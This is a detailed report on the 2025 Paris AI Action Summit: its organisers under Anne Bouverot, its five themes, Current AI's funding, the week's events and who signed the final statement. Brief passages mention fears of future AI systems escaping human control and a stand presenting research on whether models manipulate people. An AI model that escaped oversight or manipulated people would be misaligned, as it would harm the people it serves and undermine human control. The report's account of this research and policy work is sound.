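# The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025: Organisation and Agenda under Anne Bouverot

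## How France came to host the summit and who prepared it

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. French President Emmanuel Macron and Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired it. The organisers expected almost 100 countries and more than a thousand people from companies and civil society. They also organised the AI Action Week, a longer programme around the summit, held in and near Paris from 6 February. Anne Bouverot, an engineer and former telecoms executive, led the preparation as Macron's special envoy.

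The Paris summit was the third in a series. The British government hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Discussion there centred on catastrophic risks, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons of mass destruction or future systems escaping human control, and a handful of AI companies promised to let governments test new models before release. The second summit, held partly online and partly in Seoul, took place in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at that summit, voluntarily promising to identify, assess and manage severe risks from their models.

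Bouverot has given two slightly different accounts of how France came to host the summit. In July 2024, she said on the Washington AI Network podcast (*Episode 25*, 2024) that France "volunteered", partly because of Bletchley and partly because of a report on French AI policy that she had just given Macron. On 5 February 2025, she told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee that Macron had made the decision more than a year earlier, after Bletchley (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). The second account fits the dates better, because Macron received the report only in March 2024.

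When Bouverot and her co-author presented the report to members of parliament on 26 March 2024, it was already settled that France would host the summit. One of the report's seven priority recommendations was a coherent diplomatic initiative for the global governance of AI. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024), Bouverot suggested that the coming summit could be an opportunity for it. So the report probably did not cause the summit, but it gave France a purpose for it. France also wanted the summit to place France and Europe on the world map of AI, as Bouverot told the deputies twice in February 2025.

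### The special envoy

One of Macron's aides telephoned Bouverot with the offer early in 2024, while she was finishing the report. AFNU (2025), the French association for the United Nations, says the president appointed her in March 2024 to organise the summit. The post was unpaid. *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), a French government release, calls her the president's special envoy for the summit. Reporting to Macron probably helped her in December 2024, when the National Assembly brought down Prime Minister Michel Barnier's government two months before the summit opened, because Macron stayed in office while ministers changed.

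She had earned a doctorate in AI at the École normale supérieure (ENS), an elite Paris university, in the early 1990s, then left the field because she did not expect it to affect society any time soon. She spent about twenty years at the French operator Orange. In the early 2010s she was director general of the GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile operators, which promotes common technical standards among competing companies. She has described that job as diplomacy as much as telecommunications, and it is the part of her career closest to what Macron asked of her. She then ran Morpho, a maker of facial recognition and other biometric systems, until its sale in 2017.

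By the time of the summit, Bouverot chaired the board of the ENS. She also advised several technology companies, according to *Anne Bouverot*, a World Economic Forum profile from her time as summit envoy.

Bouverot came to the post through France's AI Commission, which Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, set up in September 2023. Bouverot chaired it with the economist Philippe Aghion. Its fifteen experts and fifteen rapporteurs met every Friday at the Collège de France, heard more than 600 people and consulted about 7,000 more through a government app. The commission's report made 25 recommendations and called for €5 billion of public investment a year for five years. The summit's organisers later used a similar method on an international scale, with a small core team, several hundred invited participants and an open consultation.

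Bouverot's role continued after the summit. In May 2025, the think tank Renaissance Numérique still billed her as envoy for the summit in *“OFF-The-Record Meeting” with Anne Bouverot* (2025). The Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot* page for its 2026 edition gives her a broader title, Special Envoy of the President of France for Artificial Intelligence, and she remains chair of the ENS board. She also co-chairs France's council on AI and digital affairs, according to the *Trombinoscope*, or picture directory, of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique. Her co-chair, Guillaume Poupard, worked under her on the summit.

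### The preparatory bodies

Poupard was one of five envoys, each responsible for one of the summit's themes. He covered trust in AI, Sana de Courcelles the future of work, Martin Tisné public interest AI, Roxanne Varza innovation and culture, and Henri Verdier global governance. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the envoys and Bouverot were responsible for coordinating the contact groups, the five bodies in which governments, companies, researchers and civil society worked on the themes from summer 2024.

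A French secretariat organised the meeting and its communications, while the Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs coordinated the other ministries and public agencies that contributed to the content and the programme. The ministry also contributed to the substance through Verdier, its ambassador for digital affairs, who led the governance theme.

Other governments took part through the steering committee, which brought together representatives of countries and international institutions, along with people from universities, companies and civil society. The committee gave high-level guidelines to the five contact groups, which then had to build the summit's outcomes. It met five times, which did not leave a body that large time for much drafting. The European Commission and EU member states had seats on both the committee and the groups, and an EU funding scheme, the Digital Europe Programme,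 supported the two days at the Grand Palais.

The contact groups differed a good deal in size and apparently in how intensively they worked. According to the AI Action Summit press kit, the group on public interest AI included more than 200 people and had met three times since June 2024. The group on trust involved more than 20 states, the European Commission, some 50 civil society organisations and around 30 companies. The group on the future of work had almost 40 representatives from governments, employers, unions and research.

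The governance group's two chairs, Singh and Verdier, give a fuller account of it in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. They list 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations, which met for seven months. This is a total of 52 members, whereas the press kit lists 70 partners.

Their statement also describes what the contact group produced. The members first mapped the fields that AI governance has to cover, from technical standards to safety frameworks. They then compiled a review of existing initiatives, based on what the organisations running them declared. The rapporteurs chose not to publish it, saying they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check the declarations. They left it with the group's members, the international organisations concerned and the officials working on the Global Digital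 Compact, the United Nations agreement on digital cooperation of September 2024. The chairs called discussion of how different countries' standards and policies could fit together "inconclusive". Seven months of meetings produced a shared description of the problem and working papers for the UN. That is a fair amount for 52 members with very different interests, though still some way from a decision that leaders could take.

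Official figures for the preparatory work differ. The press kit gives some 40 countries and international institutions on the steering committee and more than 700 participants in the contact groups. A reprint credited to the French president's office (Élysée, 2025) is dated 7 February 2025. *AI Action Summit* (2025), a web page of the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs dated 22 January 2025 and revised in March 2026, gives some 30 countries and institutions and more than 800 participants. New members could explain the larger committee, but the number of participants could not have fallen, since both figures count everyone who had taken part. In her introduction to the press kit, Bouverot mentions more than 700 stakeholders in the groups and, separately, 800 companies and civil society organisations that her team consulted. The ministry may have confused the participants with the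 organisations consulted, or it may have added a later count when it revised the page.

### Consultation outside the groups

People without a seat in a contact group could take part in several other ways. The organisers held five meetings for civil society, which more than 500 organisations attended. The envoys also travelled. In the week of her July 2024 podcast, Bouverot met representatives of Nigeria, South Korea, the Netherlands, India and other countries at the United Nations, and she had been in Germany the week before. A citizens' consultation drew several thousand contributions. Five bodies ran it: the French National Digital Council, the think tank The Future Society, the online platform Make.org, a technology centre at Sciences Po, and the AI & Society Institute at the ENS. Bouverot chaired the board of the ENS, so the consultation was not wholly independent of the organisers.

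About 100 "Road to the Summit" events took place around the world. The label went largely to meetings that other people were organising anyway. Bouverot said on the Washington AI Network podcast that her team was glad to partner with events it liked, hoping they would raise interest in the summit. She offered the label on air to an AI conference planned at the Kennedy Center in Washington. Such events could spread the summit's themes widely at little cost to the French state, but it is harder to see how they could change those themes.

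Three open calls gathered examples to show in Paris. The Paris Peace Forum, an organisation for international cooperation, selected about 50 public interest AI projects. The French state's investment secretariat picked 35 "AI Convergence" challenges, which Bouverot and the secretariat's head, Bruno Bonnell, presented in December 2024. A third call, "AI for Efficiency", collected examples of businesses and public administrations using AI successfully.

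The summit's broad design was in place by the middle of 2024, and the larger consultations mostly filled in the details. On the podcast, Bouverot called the exercise "not France going to tell the world what to do on AI" and said that her team was still gathering ideas. But she already had the February date and plans for a weekend of cultural events, followed by a day for companies, researchers and civil society and a day for heads of state. She also named public interest AI as the main deliverable and ruled out further voluntary commitments by companies, although the contact groups had barely begun to meet. She attributed the emphasis on public interest AI to what she kept hearing abroad from countries that lacked computing power, data and training, so she had done some listening before choosing it.

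### India as co-chair

India's role as co-chair became public only 26 days before the summit opened. When Modi met Macron in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November 2024, the Indian foreign ministry reported only that he welcomed Macron's initiative to organise a summit in France. In early January 2025, Macron told a gathering of French ambassadors that Modi would attend immediately after a state visit. The Free Press Journal's *France To Host AI Summit On Feb 11-12* covers both occasions without mentioning co-chairing. The French minister Clara Chappaz announced India's role on 15 January after a cabinet meeting, according to an Agence France-Presse story in Firstpost's *Modi, Macron, Musk & Trump* (2025).

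It is unclear when the two governments reached the agreement. Some time between Rio and mid-January seems most likely, though they may have been discussing it for longer. India did not join the preparatory work late. It sat on the steering committee and in all five contact groups, and Abhishek Singh, a senior official in its ministry of electronics and information technology, chaired the governance group with Verdier.

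Sharing the chair had a precedent in Seoul, where the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, led the leaders' session with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the previous summit. Macron instead chose a country that had not yet hosted one. The French organisers had reasons to want a large emerging economy as co-chair. They complained that only seven countries took part in all the main international AI governance initiatives, while 119 took part in none.

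Official descriptions of the partnership vary. The press kit describes India as a co-chair "fully involved" in the preparation, and the two governments' joint statement, published on the Indian prime minister's website PMIndia (2025), also describes France and India as co-chairs. The United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in France, 10-12 February* calls Macron and Modi co-hosts. India's Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser distinguishes the roles more carefully. Its page for the *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*, an official side event, describes France as the summit's host and India as its co-chair.

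That last version is the most accurate. France decided to hold the summit, chose its name and date, and ran the secretariat. The press kit's account of who prepared it lists no Indian counterpart to Bouverot. She did not mention India in the published record of her two-hour hearing before the Assemblée nationale, five days before the summit opened, though a deputy, Christelle D'Intorni, described the event as organised jointly with India. This is limited evidence, since the deputies asked mostly about French companies, jobs and electricity. But someone who shared control of a summit with another government would have had trouble describing it at such length without mentioning that government. India had real influence over one of the five themes, and a voice but no documented special power in the other four.

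India's role was more visible at the leaders' session. Modi was due to reach Paris on the evening of 10 February, after the first day's forum but in time for Macron's dinner at the Élysée Palace, according to the schedule the Indian foreign secretary gave on 7 February (Firstpost, *Modi to visit France on Feb 10, to co-chair AI Action Summit*, 2025). The next morning Macron invited him to open the plenary as co-chair, and he also gave a closing address (Embassy of India, Paris, *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He argued for wider access to AI, especially for poorer countries, and announced that India would host the next summit.

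Macron's office confirmed the same day that India would host the next summit. OdishaBytes, in *India to host next global AI summit later this year*, reported that Indian officials then expected to hold it before the end of 2025, but the AI Impact Summit met in New Delhi in February 2026. Shortly before it opened, the Indian and French embassies in Tokyo held a joint event to promote it, at which Mallick (2026), in *From Paris to Delhi*, presented the two summits as stages of one journey. In Delhi, India had its own secretariat and the first say over the agenda, both of which it had lacked in Paris.

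## The five themes and what each was meant to produce

Five days before the summit opened, Bouverot told the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee to expect two concrete initiatives, a foundation for public interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI. In the other fields, according to the Assembly's record, she hoped to create momentum through practical action or by bringing participants closer to agreement. The organisers therefore expected more from some themes than from others. Public interest AI got a foundation with promises of several hundred million dollars, and the environment got the coalition, though it had no theme of its own. The other four themes mostly produced plans, principles and working papers.

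### Public interest AI

The AI Action Summit press kit named three problems with the way AI was developing. Inequality was growing between those who control AI and those who only use it. A few private companies were making most of the progress, which left many countries without any control over a critical technology. Scarce data and scattered projects were also slowing work on social problems such as cancer. As a remedy, the organisers proposed a global platform to support datasets, open models and tools that any state or organisation could reuse.

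Bouverot's favourite example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. DeepMind trained it on a public database that biologists had filled over decades. She wanted the foundation to make more databases like that possible, and to pay for datasets in languages that AI handles poorly.

Martin Tisné, the theme's envoy, argued in an interview with Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, that the bottleneck for public interest AI is data, not computing power. Governments hold much of the useful data, but the public cannot easily access it. Governments could also create datasets that companies cannot. Tisné also wanted to support small models for specific uses, which need less energy and are easier to deploy safely. His argument is plausible for such models, but much less so for models meant to compete with the largest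 ones.

The foundation, Current AI, adopted data, openness and accountability as its three areas of work. In its launch press release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), Macron went further and spoke of giving partners access to "data, infrastructures and computing power". Countries had told Bouverot that they lacked computing power, data and training, so Current AI was at best a partial answer for them.

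### The money behind Current AI

At the February hearing, the committee's chair, Bruno Fuchs, asked Bouverot about a foundation with €2.5 billion over five years, a figure he said she had recently mentioned. According to the Assemblée nationale record, she described the foundation's purpose in her reply but did not give an amount. She had said elsewhere that she wanted partner governments to pay half the cost, industry a quarter and philanthropy a quarter.

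At the launch on 11 February, the figure was $400 million, or €387 million according to Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025). The table applies Bouverot's split to both sums.

| Source of funds | Planned share | Share of €2.5 billion | Share of €387 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 50% | €1.25 billion | about €194 million |
| Industry | 25% | €625 million | about €97 million |
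| Philanthropy | 25% | €625 million | about €97 million |

The launch sum was about 15% of the amount Fuchs had mentioned. The larger figure remained a target, though in dollars. Kahn reported that Current AI hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, about €2.4 billion at the same exchange rate. Bouverot had probably been describing a fundraising goal, and Fuchs mistook it for a budget.

It is harder to establish who paid. The Current AI press release lists seven core partners without giving amounts: the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. According to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), France put in €100 million. This is a quarter of the launch sum and a little over half of what Bouverot's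 formula would have required from all governments. Other governments would have had to add about €94 million to meet it.

The other countries may not have contributed money. The press release lists eight of them as partners (Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland) and mentions investment by "other leading governments". But it says the countries pledged to support the partnership and promote AI in the public interest, which need not involve money. The list of countries is also uncertain. A French text of the summit's declaration, hosted by the Gendarmerie nationale, has a footnote that apparently names the initiative's founders. It includes India, the summit's co-chair, and omits Switzerland.

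Two features of the funding fit poorly with the theme's aims. The organisers had complained that a few private companies dominated AI, yet one of those companies, Google, became a core partner. Tisné also had an unusual number of roles. He designed the initiative as France's envoy, ran the AI Collaborative, which helped to fund it, and appears in the press release as Current AI's founder. These roles probably helped him raise money quickly, but they gave him a stake in the outcome before the contact group had finished its discussions.

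Stanciuc reported in July 2026, seventeen months after the launch, that Current AI had only just started spending. Commitments stood at just over $400 million, hardly more than at the summit, against an unchanged target of $2.5 billion over five years. Its chief executive is now Ayah Bdeir, who previously ran AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. She wants to build a free public alternative to commercial AI, modelled on the World Wide Web, and says her backers expect no financial return.

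### Future of work

Sana de Courcelles's group believed that AI was already changing jobs and working methods, and that governments and employers needed to track the effects from the beginning. Its main proposal was a network of observatories. According to the summit's press kit, the network would let international, national and private bodies that study AI at work share what they learned. The group also began an initiative to measure the effects of AI and of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or assess people's work. The summit's declaration endorsed the idea of a network, but the press kit named neither a host nor a budget for it.

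For employers, the group preferred good practice to binding rules. It called for voluntary commitments by companies and "sustained social dialogue", meaning regular discussion among employers, unions and governments. It also planned practical help, such as tools to avoid discrimination against women in recruitment, and staff policies that encourage training. There was a case for this approach, because the group contained both employers and unions, who would have struggled to agree on binding rules within a few months, and nobody yet had good measurements on which to base such rules. The weakness is that the organisers offered their tools to those who "wish to take the path of responsible AI", so other employers could ignore them.

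At the February hearing, several deputies raised worries about AI's effect on work. Maud Petit asked Bouverot what supported her view that AI would be good for employment overall. According to the Assemblée nationale record, Bouverot cited research by Philippe Aghion, her former co-chair on the AI Commission, which found productivity gains at firms that had invested early in AI. She added that AI would automate some tasks, create new occupations and transform many existing ones, so training was essential. Higher productivity at individual firms is weak evidence about total employment, because those firms may grow at their competitors' expense or need fewer people for the same output.

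Another deputy, Jean-Louis Roumégas, asked about workers in Kenya, Madagascar and India who prepare training data for AI companies, often for low pay. None of the three speakers answered him in the published record. The press kit's account of the theme discusses people whose jobs AI may change but does not mention these workers.

Bouverot told the deputies that the sustainability coalition would address AI's effects on work as well as on the environment, but the version launched six days later covered only the environment.

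### Innovation and culture

Roxanne Varza's theme combined two aims that can easily conflict. The organisers wanted businesses and public bodies to adopt AI faster, in more languages and with lower barriers for small companies. They also wanted to protect artists, writers and journalists, whose work AI developers use to train models. Much of this work is under copyright, and its creators generally want a say in how companies use it and a share of the proceeds.

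The AI Action Summit press kit called copyright and payment for creators "a key focus of the Summit" and proposed to reassert the importance of both. It also called for "equitable business models" and welcomed joint efforts to produce and distribute reliable news. But it did not propose a licensing system, a method for setting payments or a requirement that developers disclose their training data. Without disclosure, a novelist has little chance of finding out whether a company used her books, let alone of charging for them.

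Céline Calvez, a deputy from Macron's party, asked Bouverot how to reconcile sharing value fairly with letting AI spread freely in culture. Bouverot's reply in the Assemblée nationale record covers AI training courses and the general purpose of the summit, but not payment. Neither of the two concrete initiatives she had announced that morning dealt with copyright, so creators who had hoped for a way to get paid had good reason to complain that the theme offered them little.

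The press kit did promise one large project under this heading, to bring public interest innovation to more languages, countries and sectors. This was probably Current AI, since linguistic diversity was among the foundation's priorities. If so, the most substantial product listed under Varza's theme belonged to Tisné's theme.

### The environment and the Coalition for Sustainable AI

The organisers placed their work on the environment at the end of the innovation and culture theme, although more than 150 organisations in 20 countries had contributed to that work. The AI Action Summit press kit said AI's energy use was on "an untenable trajectory" and cited forecasts that the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. In her introduction to the kit, Bouverot wrote that the digital and environmental transitions had to be planned together.

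She had described the coalition before the summit as an informal body that would agree on standard measures of AI's environmental impact and encourage more efficient hardware and software through rankings and possibly research prizes. The measures were needed because the figures are scattered. "Nobody has all of the numbers," said Sasha Luccioni, who leads climate work at the AI company Hugging Face. Luccioni said that developers often do not disclose how long they trained a model and that data centre operators do not publish details of their chips' energy use.

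France founded the coalition with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, ten countries and five international organisations. UNEP's version of the announcement (2025), which has the same title and is dated six days after the launch, reports over 100 partners, including eleven countries, so partners were evidently still joining.

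The membership is broad but has large gaps. Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, joined, as did IBM, Baidu, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and the French electricity company EDF. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI are missing from the ministry's list, though they are among the companies whose energy use matters most. The governments of the United States, China and India are also missing.

At the launch, the ecology minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, cited a roadmap for standards on AI's environmental impact as one concrete result. According to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition, more than 30 public and private partners drew it up. It contains guidelines for assessing AI systems and identifies where the main international standards bodies could work together. The ministry also listed a competition in which more than 60 teams designed energy-efficient models for environmental tasks,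 and a position paper by a community of 36 scientists, companies and institutions. The International Energy Agency announced an observatory on energy and AI. Bouverot had told the deputies that the coalition would create a similar observatory, which would also measure the impact of individual queries and industrial uses.

Members or the French state had started much of this work before the coalition existed, so the list is better evidence of interest in the subject than of what the coalition could do. Two more publications were due later in 2025, a UNEP guide to buying energy-efficient data centres and an ITU working group's report on measuring AI's footprint. The ministry said the coalition was for dialogue and joint projects and mentioned no requirement for members to publish their energy use, so the coalition did not directly remove the obstacle Luccioni had identified.

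France also had a commercial interest in defining the problem this way. The press kit presented the country's low-carbon electricity, most of it nuclear, as a reason to build data centres there, and Bouverot made the same case to the deputies. Moving AI to cleaner electricity reduces emissions but does not limit AI's total energy use. Her other answer, smaller models for specific tasks, addresses energy use more directly.

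### Trust in AI

Guillaume Poupard's group organised its work around "science, solutions and standards". The AI Action Summit press kit describes these as three kinds of public goods, meaning resources that should be available to everyone.

Science meant a shared understanding of what AI systems can do and what risks they carry. The main product of this work, which began at the Bletchley summit, was the *International AI Safety Report*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report with the backing of 30 countries, and it came out shortly before the Paris summit. Solutions meant open technical tools that any country could use to deal with those risks. Standards meant common technical requirements, so that countries would not each demand something different and developers everywhere would move towards a high level of safety.

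The formula implies an order of work in which researchers establish that a risk is real, engineers build a way to test for it or reduce it, and standards bodies turn the method into a requirement. This makes sense for a well-understood problem such as software vulnerabilities. It works less well where scientists disagree, because engineers and standards bodies then have no agreed findings to work from. Bouverot accepted this limit, saying that she wanted to work from "whatever level of consensus is reached", but her critics on safety did not accept it.

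The group's stated priorities were cybersecurity, malicious use of AI, the manipulation of information, and discrimination. It also planned to review companies' existing voluntary commitments. The law firm Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025) summarises the theme's aim as consolidating trust mechanisms on the basis of an objective scientific consensus.

The organisers had promised several products on information manipulation, some to assess how much harm AI does and others to show how AI can help. According to the text of the declaration hosted by the Gendarmerie nationale, the signatories committed to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and to make AI more transparent. This is a statement of intent, well short of the tools and common standards in Poupard's formula. The environmental roadmap was a more definite step towards standards.

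### Global governance

Henri Verdier's theme was AI governance. Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry who spoke alongside Bouverot at the February hearing, said there were more than 300 initiatives in this field, according to the Assemblée nationale record. They came from governments, companies, international bodies and others. In the AI Action Summit press kit, the organisers cited examples including the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and an agreement on deceptive AI in elections that only companies had signed. They argued that this governance was strict on paper but lax in practice, because no competent institution checked whether companies kept their promises. Differences between legal systems hurt small companies most, since they could least afford lawyers.

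Many countries also had no part in these arrangements. The organisers said that seven countries, including France, took part in all the main initiatives and 119 took part in none. This count goes back to *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report that a United Nations advisory body published in September 2024. The body examined seven prominent non-UN initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. The organisers did not explain why their second figure is one higher.

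The number of countries in none of the sampled initiatives is better evidence of exclusion than the number in all seven, because one of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, which no other country could have joined. Most of the 118 countries in none of them are in the global South. However, the count leaves out work within the UN, such as the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. Many of the 118 had therefore taken part in some international work on AI, though not in the groups where the leading AI powers were meeting.

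The organisers concluded that "one single governance initiative is not the answer" and that existing bodies should coordinate better. They cited the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments due to meet in Paris on 9 February, as one such body. A new organisation would have been one more body to coordinate, and the large powers would probably not have given it much authority. But better coordination alone does not give a say to countries that belong to none of the existing bodies. To include them, the organisers looked to the UN's Global Digital Compact, whose recommendations they wanted to help carry out.

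## The week of 6 to 11 February 2025, day by day

AI Action Week began with researchers, turned to the general public at the weekend, and brought company heads and political leaders together on the last two days. About a hundred smaller events ran alongside the main programme. According to the Assemblée nationale record, Bouverot told the deputies that the purpose was to help everyone understand AI better and find their way in a future it would increasingly influence.

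### Science days, 6 and 7 February

The Institut Polytechnique de Paris, a group of engineering schools, hosted a conference called "AI, Science and Society" on its campus on the Saclay plateau outside Paris. Bouverot opened it with the presidents of the institute and of the École Polytechnique. The audience included researchers, students, entrepreneurs, and officials from embassies, the UN and the OECD. The summit's organisers wanted the week's discussions to start from established scientific findings.

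Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025) lists 94 speakers. Several criticised how developers currently build AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that machine learning needed to give systems a real representation of the world so that they could reason and plan. Michael Jordan, of Berkeley and the French research institute Inria, favoured systems of many cooperating agents, an idea he took from economics. He wanted regulators to look at the equilibria of such systems (the patterns that emerge once people and software have adjusted to one another) rather than the underlying algorithms.

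Other sessions covered AI in science, its economic effects and its energy consumption. Emmanuel Candès presented a model for mathematical reasoning that needed a thousandth of the usual training data. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson said that technology would not produce growth without suitable education and public investment. Philippe Aghion was more optimistic because he expected AI to speed up the discovery of new materials and products. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, argued for democratic control of AI rather than control by experts or markets.

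The institute also reported a consensus that artificial general intelligence did not yet exist and might never exist as classically defined. A consensus on the first point is believable, but any consensus on the second was at most among the people in the room. OpenAI and its competitors were racing to build such systems, and several of their chief executives were due in Paris three days later.

### The cultural weekend and the Global Partnership on AI, 8 and 9 February

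The weekend events were open to the public, and the Ministry of Culture published the programme. The two venues Bouverot named to the deputies were the François-Mitterrand site of the national library and the Conciergerie, a medieval royal palace and later a prison. According to the AI Action Summit press kit, the organisers planned to show art made with AI and hold debates on copyright, heritage and the future of museums. The debates let artists and the public discuss copyright, but the heads of the AI companies were not due at the Grand Palais until Monday.

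On Sunday 9 February, ministers from the Global Partnership on AI met the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The organisers had said that the ministers would agree on an action plan for 2025. *L’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a French Foreign Ministry memo from May, describes an informal meeting of the partnership's 44 members and does not mention a plan. It reports progress on admitting new members, with Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda announcing their interest. This was a modest step towards more inclusive governance, given how many countries belonged to none of the main initiatives.

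### The forum at the Grand Palais, 10 February

The summit itself opened on Monday at the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall near the Champs-Élysées. Participants needed an invitation, and Bouverot had told the deputies that more people wanted to come than the building could hold. That morning, the start-up news site Maddyness (2025) reported that she would open the forum with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist.

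Talks, round tables and demonstrations then ran at the same time in different parts of the building. Their subjects included work, cyberattacks and misinformation, governance, AI for the public good, and the risks of AI. The organisers wanted most of the day to be about solutions AI could offer. They also expected participants to use the day to meet one another, since many had never been at the same event before.

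At the February hearing, the deputy Michel Guiniot noted that one session was about "efficient" governance of AI, and that the word had appeared soon after Donald Trump created a department of government efficiency under Elon Musk. Bouverot replied that her team had chosen the titles of the round tables long before the previous fortnight and had not picked the words for political reasons.

The timetable in the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement's *France 2030 & IA* (2025) shows how tightly the organisers had packed the day. Five teams from the "AI Convergence" challenges each had about ten minutes on the central stage, and four more took turns at a single stand. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, had the stand from 8.30 to 10.00 to present its work on whether advanced models can manipulate people. By mid-afternoon, the stand was occupied by a company that used AI to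 design polymers.

The final demonstrations were due to come from Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google; John Elkann, chairman of the carmaker Stellantis; and two French AI organisations, Mistral AI and the research laboratory Kyutai. Macron was to close the forum at 5.30 p.m. and then host a dinner at the Élysée Palace for a much smaller group of other leaders and a few prominent people in AI.

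### The leaders' session, 11 February

Heads of state and government met in plenary at the Grand Palais on Tuesday morning, joined by guests from companies, civil society and international organisations. The organisers described the session as a discussion of the main actions countries should take together. It was probably more for speeches and public support than for negotiation, since the newsletter Transformer had already published a draft of the final statement.

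The finished text is the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The version on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada sets out six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- good conditions for innovation, without market concentration
- AI that improves work and labour markets
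- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- better coordination of international governance

As steps towards these priorities, the signatories cited the launch of the public interest AI platform (Current AI), the summit series' first discussion of AI and energy, and the planned network of observatories on work. They also reaffirmed support for two bodies that the Global Digital Compact had proposed, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent international scientific panel.

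The statement contains no deadlines, sums of money or enforceable duties. It lists several future meetings, including ones in Kigali and Thailand, but omits the summit that Modi announced that day. The drafters had presumably finished before France and India were ready to make that summit public.

On 18 March, the French AI minister, Clara Chappaz, told deputies that a joint statement signed at the summit aimed to regulate the use of algorithms in sensitive fields, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). The leaders' statement contains no such rules. She may have meant a separate declaration on keeping human control over weapons that use AI. Participants also adopted a charter on public interest AI and a pledge on trustworthy AI at work, and the French Foreign Ministry counted about 60 products of the summit in all.

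### Who signed the statement

The early list on the Canadian website has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. By May, the French Foreign Ministry reported 64 countries and international organisations. China, India, Brazil, Canada and Japan all signed, an unusually wide range of governments for a text on AI. But the early list included all 27 EU member states, almost half of its countries, and only seven African countries. The organisers had more success bringing China and Europe together than bringing in the countries missing from other AI initiatives.

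The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the statement. A British government spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. The American position has to be inferred from Vice President JD Vance's speech to the plenary, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. All About Industries' *Boosting AI* reports that he criticised the EU's "safe AI" approach. If these were the real reasons, a single change to the text would probably not have satisfied both governments, because the British wanted more on security and Vance wanted less regulation.

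Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired Chappaz's hearing, offered other explanations. She said the Americans wanted to keep their lead whatever the consequences, and the British wanted to leave themselves room to catch up. Chappaz replied that Britain had been closely involved in the preparatory work and that France still hoped to win it over. The Assemblée nationale record does not specify what the British had asked for during that work.

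### Business Day and the other events of 11 February

While the leaders met, companies and investors gathered at Station F, a large Paris start-up campus directed by Roxanne Varza, the envoy for innovation and culture. The programme for Business Day covered practical uses of AI, recent technical progress and the financing of AI companies. Because it overlapped with the plenary, most of the businesses there did not take part in the leaders' discussion, though Macron planned to tour the site in the afternoon. The week was due to end at Station F with a party organised with OpenAI, Hugging Face and the French start-up H.

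The investment secretariat had its own room for almost three hours. Bruno Bonnell opened the session, which included prizes for seven programming competitions on problems such as deepfakes and locusts in Africa. A panel then discussed quantum computing and AI. Other teams presented at their stand a system for detecting oxygen deprivation in newborn babies and an assistant for operators refuelling a nuclear reactor.

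Two of the official side events covered subjects on the summit's agenda. The École normale supérieure held one on AI and democracy, and the Ministry for the Ecological Transition, which led the Coalition for Sustainable AI, held one on the environment.

A third event was a cyber crisis exercise organised by ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, at Campus Cyber, a centre for the security industry. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) explains that AI and cybersecurity experts were not cooperating enough, so the agency brought them together for half a day. They worked through two scenarios in which attackers compromised an AI system's supply chain, meaning the outside models, data and software it depends on. The participants represented 70 companies and about 20 nationalities, and discussed 11 guiding questions.

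Their main conclusion was that an AI system is first of all an information system, so the usual security practices still apply. But they also identified problems specific to AI. Organisations have to protect a model's weights (the numerical values it acquires in training) and check whether anyone has tampered with the training data. Experts still share little information about weaknesses in models, and some systems are so opaque that investigators may be unable to find out what went wrong. The participants recommended designing systems from the start to keep records that investigators can analyse.

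ANSSI published the exercise materials in English for any organisation to reuse. The recommendations do not bind the participants or the agency, but the exercise came closer than most of the week's events to the trust group's formula of science, solutions and standards, because it started from a risk analysis that 19 countries had signed and ended with a practical tool.

### Attendance and cost

The table compares the organisers' expectations, or press forecasts, with the figures published afterwards.

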